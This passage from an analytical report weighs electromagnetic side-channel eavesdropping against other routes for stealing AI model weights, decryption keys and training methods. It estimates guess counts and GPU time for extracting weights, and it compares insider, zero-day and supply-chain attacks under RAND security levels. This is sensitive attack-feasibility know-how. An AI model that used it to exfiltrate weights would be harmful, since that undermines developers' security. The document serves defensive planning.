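The same kind of limit applies to a passive eavesdropper. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues used a receiver that covered a band 2 MHz wide. By the standard formula for channel capacity, it could pick up 5 kilobits per second of information about the weights only if the part of the signal that depends on the weights had at least 1/580 of the noise's power. Nobody appears to have measured that ratio for a data-center rack.

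### Weights: the number of guesses

The eavesdropper also has to work out the weights from the recordings by testing guesses, and Kraken gives upper and lower bounds on the number of guesses. Each result that the attack on Llama targets is a sum of eight products, each with a different weight. If the attacker can hold the inputs for seven of the weights constant, those seven products add up to one unknown 32-bit number. The attacker has to guess that number together with the eighth weight, which has 5,106 plausible values, or about 12 bits. The upper bound is therefore about 44 bits, or about 18 trillion combinations per weight. If the attacker already knows the other seven weights, only the 5,106 values remain to be tested, which is the lower bound.

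The table applies both figures to a model with a trillion weights. It assumes that one GPU can test a billion guesses per second, which is generous because the GPU has to compare each guess with thousands of traces.

| | Guesses for a trillion weights | Time on one GPU | Time on 40,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: 5,106 per weight | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 59 days | 2 minutes |
| Ceiling: 2⁴⁴ per weight | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 560 million years | 14,000 years |

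With present methods, the ceiling is the better guide. An attacker who recovers eight weights in order reaches the floor only for the last one, because until then at least one other unknown weight contributes to the sum. Even the ceiling depends on holding inputs constant, which is very difficult with a language model. Otherwise, a simple search has to guess all eight 16-bit weights together, which have as many possible combinations as a 128-bit encryption key.

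A cleverer search might reduce the work by guessing the 32-bit number in pieces. An attacker who could pick out single multiplications inside a Tensor Core could ignore the other seven weights, which would reduce the work to roughly the floor. Horvath and colleagues expect that attacks on language models will have to work this way, but nobody has published one. With such an attack, the difficulty of guessing would no longer protect the weights, and the remaining obstacles would be collecting a clean signal and knowing the inputs.

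By this calculation, smaller targets are already feasible. Searching for the 10 million weights of a LoRA update would take 40,000 GPUs about 51 days, even at the ceiling. Horvath and colleagues consider such a search practical for an attacker with enough computing power.

The number of traces does not grow in the same way, because a single trace can capture computations with many weights, each at its own moment, and the attacker can search the same recordings for each one. In Kraken's near-field experiment, one choice of inputs exposed eight weights at once. Kraken used 2 million traces to look for each weight from a metre away. Recording a separate set for each of a trillion weights would take 63 million years at 1,000 traces per second.

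Recording time instead depends on how many sets of inputs the attack needs and how many sensors are needed to cover every GPU holding part of the model. The search does require more computing power as the number of weights grows, and Horvath and colleagues name computing power as the main obstacle to extracting a full model.

### A key for a stolen copy

A 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second to send at 5 kilobits per second. Passive attacks can get keys too. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment.

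A key is useless by itself, so the thief also needs a copy of the weights encrypted with it. The copy may be easier to get than the key, because operators have less reason to guard data that nobody can read. It might come from a backup, a discarded drive or a tapped link between sites. The thief can take the copy one year and the key the next unless the operator changes the key in between, so changing keys regularly gives the thief less time to get both.

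Stealing a decryption key by radio is the most plausible way for emanations to contribute to the theft of a whole model. It makes sense for an attacker who can reach the storage or the network links but not the machines that run the model. An intruder who controls one of those machines does not need the key, because the weights are already decrypted in the machine's memory.

### Architecture and training methods

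A ten-page description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes, which would take 48 seconds to send. Some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based partly on a workshop with 20 experts. Its example is the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models.

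Such ideas can be worth as much as a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one finished model, stolen methods improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But they are valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use them.

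A GPU's emissions reveal only part of this knowledge. They can show the layers of a network built from familiar parts, but not how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. That information is in documents, code and people's heads, so an eavesdropper would do better to target screens and conversations in the research offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include radio shielding at the fourth of their five security levels, whereas RAND's earlier report on weights requires none at SL4.

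A secret small enough to leak through a slow radio channel is also small enough for an employee to memorize, so emanations have no advantage over other routes for stealing small secrets. The workshop's participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat, which includes bribing staff, placing an agent among them and drawing out secrets in friendly conversation. Attackers can also steal information just by looking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 trial at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information this way in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes.

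### The other routes

RAND's report on securing model weights lists 38 ways to attack an AI developer, in nine categories, and side channels are one of the 38. Experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to succeed for five classes of attacker. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion.

RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack route it protects against. The level at which a defence first appears therefore roughly indicates how hard the experts thought the attack was.

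| Route | What the attacker needs | What it can yield | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A careless or deceived user | Whatever that user can open | SL1 |
| Software flaws | A flaw in a machine the attacker can reach | Whatever is on the machine | SL1 |
| Physical entry | A way past the guards | Drives, or a place for a sensor | SL1 |
| Supply-chain attack | Control of a supplier's software or hardware | Lasting access to its customers | SL1 for software, SL3 for hardware |
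| Insiders | Someone to bribe, threaten or place | Weights, keys or ideas | SL3 |
| Emanations | A receiver close to the equipment | Mostly keys, model structure and timing | SL4 |

RAND counts eight routes that are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. It places TEMPEST protection at SL4, which suggests that side channels are one of the eight.

A few figures show how strong the competition is:

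- **Credentials.** At RAND's 2025 workshop, experts rated social engineering (tricking staff) and the use of exposed passwords as feasible even for amateurs.
- **Software flaws.** A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. On average, one remains useful for almost seven years before somebody else makes it public.
- **Insiders.** Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed the director of the RAND centre that produced the report on weights. Nevo argues that if 50 employees can each copy the weights, and each is 98% certain not to, the chance of a leak is still almost two-thirds.
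- **Supply chain.** In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom analysts link to Russian intelligence tampered with one company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed them, and the hackers had roughly 14 months before anyone noticed.
- **Physical entry.** An ordinary-looking USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs $180.

Some attackers need no more access than an ordinary customer has. In distillation, they train a new model on the original model's answers. The copy is imperfect but might be good enough for some purposes.

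RAND scored routes into an average technology company with only basic security, so its scores are a good guide for a developer in that position but much less informative about a site that has already closed the easy routes. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it merely brought the thief closer to the weights. A score above 1 for side channels, however high, therefore does not show that anyone could steal a full set of weights that way.

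### Where the experts disagree

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed widely about side channels and "zero-days at scale", meaning direct access to a large stock of unknown software flaws. RAND found more disagreement about methods that only a few attackers use or that academics rarely study. It also found more disagreement about what states can do than what criminals can do.

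The two disputes are connected. Nevo points out that Chinese rules require researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. A state with dozens of unused flaws has little reason to collect emanations from outside a networked data center. If states have few unused flaws, or defenders start finding flaws faster than attackers do, collecting emanations becomes more attractive by comparison.

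By 2026 the dispute over shielding had become clearer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that protection against side channels was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. People from intelligence agencies may know of attacks that have never become public, and many told RAND that most major state operations never do. They may also be used to working in buildings that must be shielded.

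Neither group's opinion is strong evidence. Of the workshop's 20 participants, three listed hardware security as an expertise and only one listed radio attacks. People with inside knowledge have not always favoured shielding. The Joint Security Commission, for example, advised against most TEMPEST measures inside the United States.

### "Close the cheaper routes first"

One position is that emanations are a distraction until a developer has dealt with the easier attacks. A thief needs only one way in, so shielding a hall doesn't make it safer if it has a weak password. Nevo describes the software used to train and run AI models as shockingly insecure even by the industry's standards. Jaikaran and Benson likewise expect ordinary hacking to be enough for nearly all attackers.

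The cheaper measures also give a far better return. Nevo calculates that cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of a leak from 64% to 18%. This is somewhat inconvenient, while a shield for a 100-megawatt hall costs at least $24 million. RAND similarly advises putting mature controls in place at one level before paying for the next.

On this view, developers should spend first on access controls, prompt software updates and checks on staff and suppliers, then on guards and searches for planted devices, and last on shielding. Guards and searches also stop the sensors that successful attacks on GPU weights have needed, so a developer gets some protection against emanations before it pays for shielding.

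The argument is weaker against the most capable states. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full cost, because a state that has already built the equipment and trained the staff can reuse them at little cost. An eavesdropper outside the fence is also less likely to be caught than a recruiter or a hacker, and a cautious government may value that more than speed.

A confirmed case of passive collection from a commercial data center would count heavily against this position. So would a series of realistic tests in which skilled attackers failed to get in by any ordinary route, because that would mean the developer had finished the cheaper work of securing those routes. New laboratory results on small GPU boards should count for little, since they do not make the other routes any harder.

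### "Shield what is cut off from networks"

A second view is that emanations start to matter once a site has no outside network connection. An attacker can no longer log in from abroad, so they turn to people, deliveries and signals instead. The Soviet implants in typewriters in Moscow are a precedent, because the typewriters had no network connection to hack.

Shielding can be worth more once a site is better protected against other kinds of theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ordinary site faces a 50% chance of theft by hacking, 20% through insiders and 1% through emanations. If the three are independent, the total risk is 60.4%, and perfect shielding lowers it to 60%. Now suppose the developer isolates the site and vets its staff, which cuts the first two risks to 2% and 1%. The total is about 4%, and shielding lowers it to about 3%. Shielding now prevents more than twice as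 many thefts as before, and it removes a quarter of the remaining risk instead of less than a hundredth. If attackers respond to the isolation by putting more effort into emanations, shielding is worth even more.

Isolation also makes covert channels more important, because malicious software on an isolated machine cannot send data out over the internet.

Past attacks on isolated networks only partly support this position. RAND cites a review that found 17 families of malware designed to cross air gaps over 15 years, all of which used USB devices. Thieves normally get data out by USB too, although researchers have demonstrated many radio and acoustic channels. Isolation is also often incomplete. One expert told RAND that secret government networks make about 300 unintended outside connections a year.

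A developer who accepts this argument should isolate the network first, then control portable media and test for accidental connections. Shielding comes next, starting with the devices that hold the keys, because keys are the easiest secret to get out of an isolated site and these devices are the cheapest to enclose. Shielding the hall can wait until the developer has measured how much it leaks.

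Finding a working radio channel in a real isolated facility would considerably strengthen the case that emanations are a serious threat to such sites. Repeatedly tracing thefts from these sites to USB drives and employees would weaken it, though investigators are more likely to find a USB drive than a distant receiver.

### "Design the shield in now"

The third position is that developers should start on shielding early. A company can change its passwords in a day and its access rules in a few months, but it cannot easily lay a steel floor under 550 working racks. RAND advises developers who need to reach several security levels within a few years to start early on measures that take a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielding among those measures, because starting early keeps the option open even if the developer never uses it.

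By the earlier estimate, shielding a hall during construction can be worth the money even if emanations are not a likely route today and the developer will probably never need the shield. An eavesdropper can also store recordings and analyse them years later with better techniques, so a shield added in 2029 would not protect signals recorded in 2027. This risk matters more for keys and long-lived methods than for the weights of a model that newer ones have overtaken.

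A developer who orders a shield today risks paying for the wrong thing. Nobody has published how strongly a current AI rack radiates, so the developer has to guess how much attenuation the site needs. American military offices often overspent in this way in the 1980s. The shield could also take money and attention from weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

A developer can get much of the benefit for less by laying the steel floor and planning the openings without finishing the enclosure. That work comes early in the schedule even if shielding is a low priority. Work on passwords, software and staff can go on at the same time, mostly with different people.

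Measurements at the fence of an existing hall could change this position more than any new attack. If distance and ordinary walls already hide everything except slow changes in power, even the steel floor is hard to justify. But if a receiver at the fence can follow the layers of a model, the case for a full shield in the next building becomes much stronger. A quick and cheap way to enclose racks in a running hall would also weaken the argument, because a developer could then wait.
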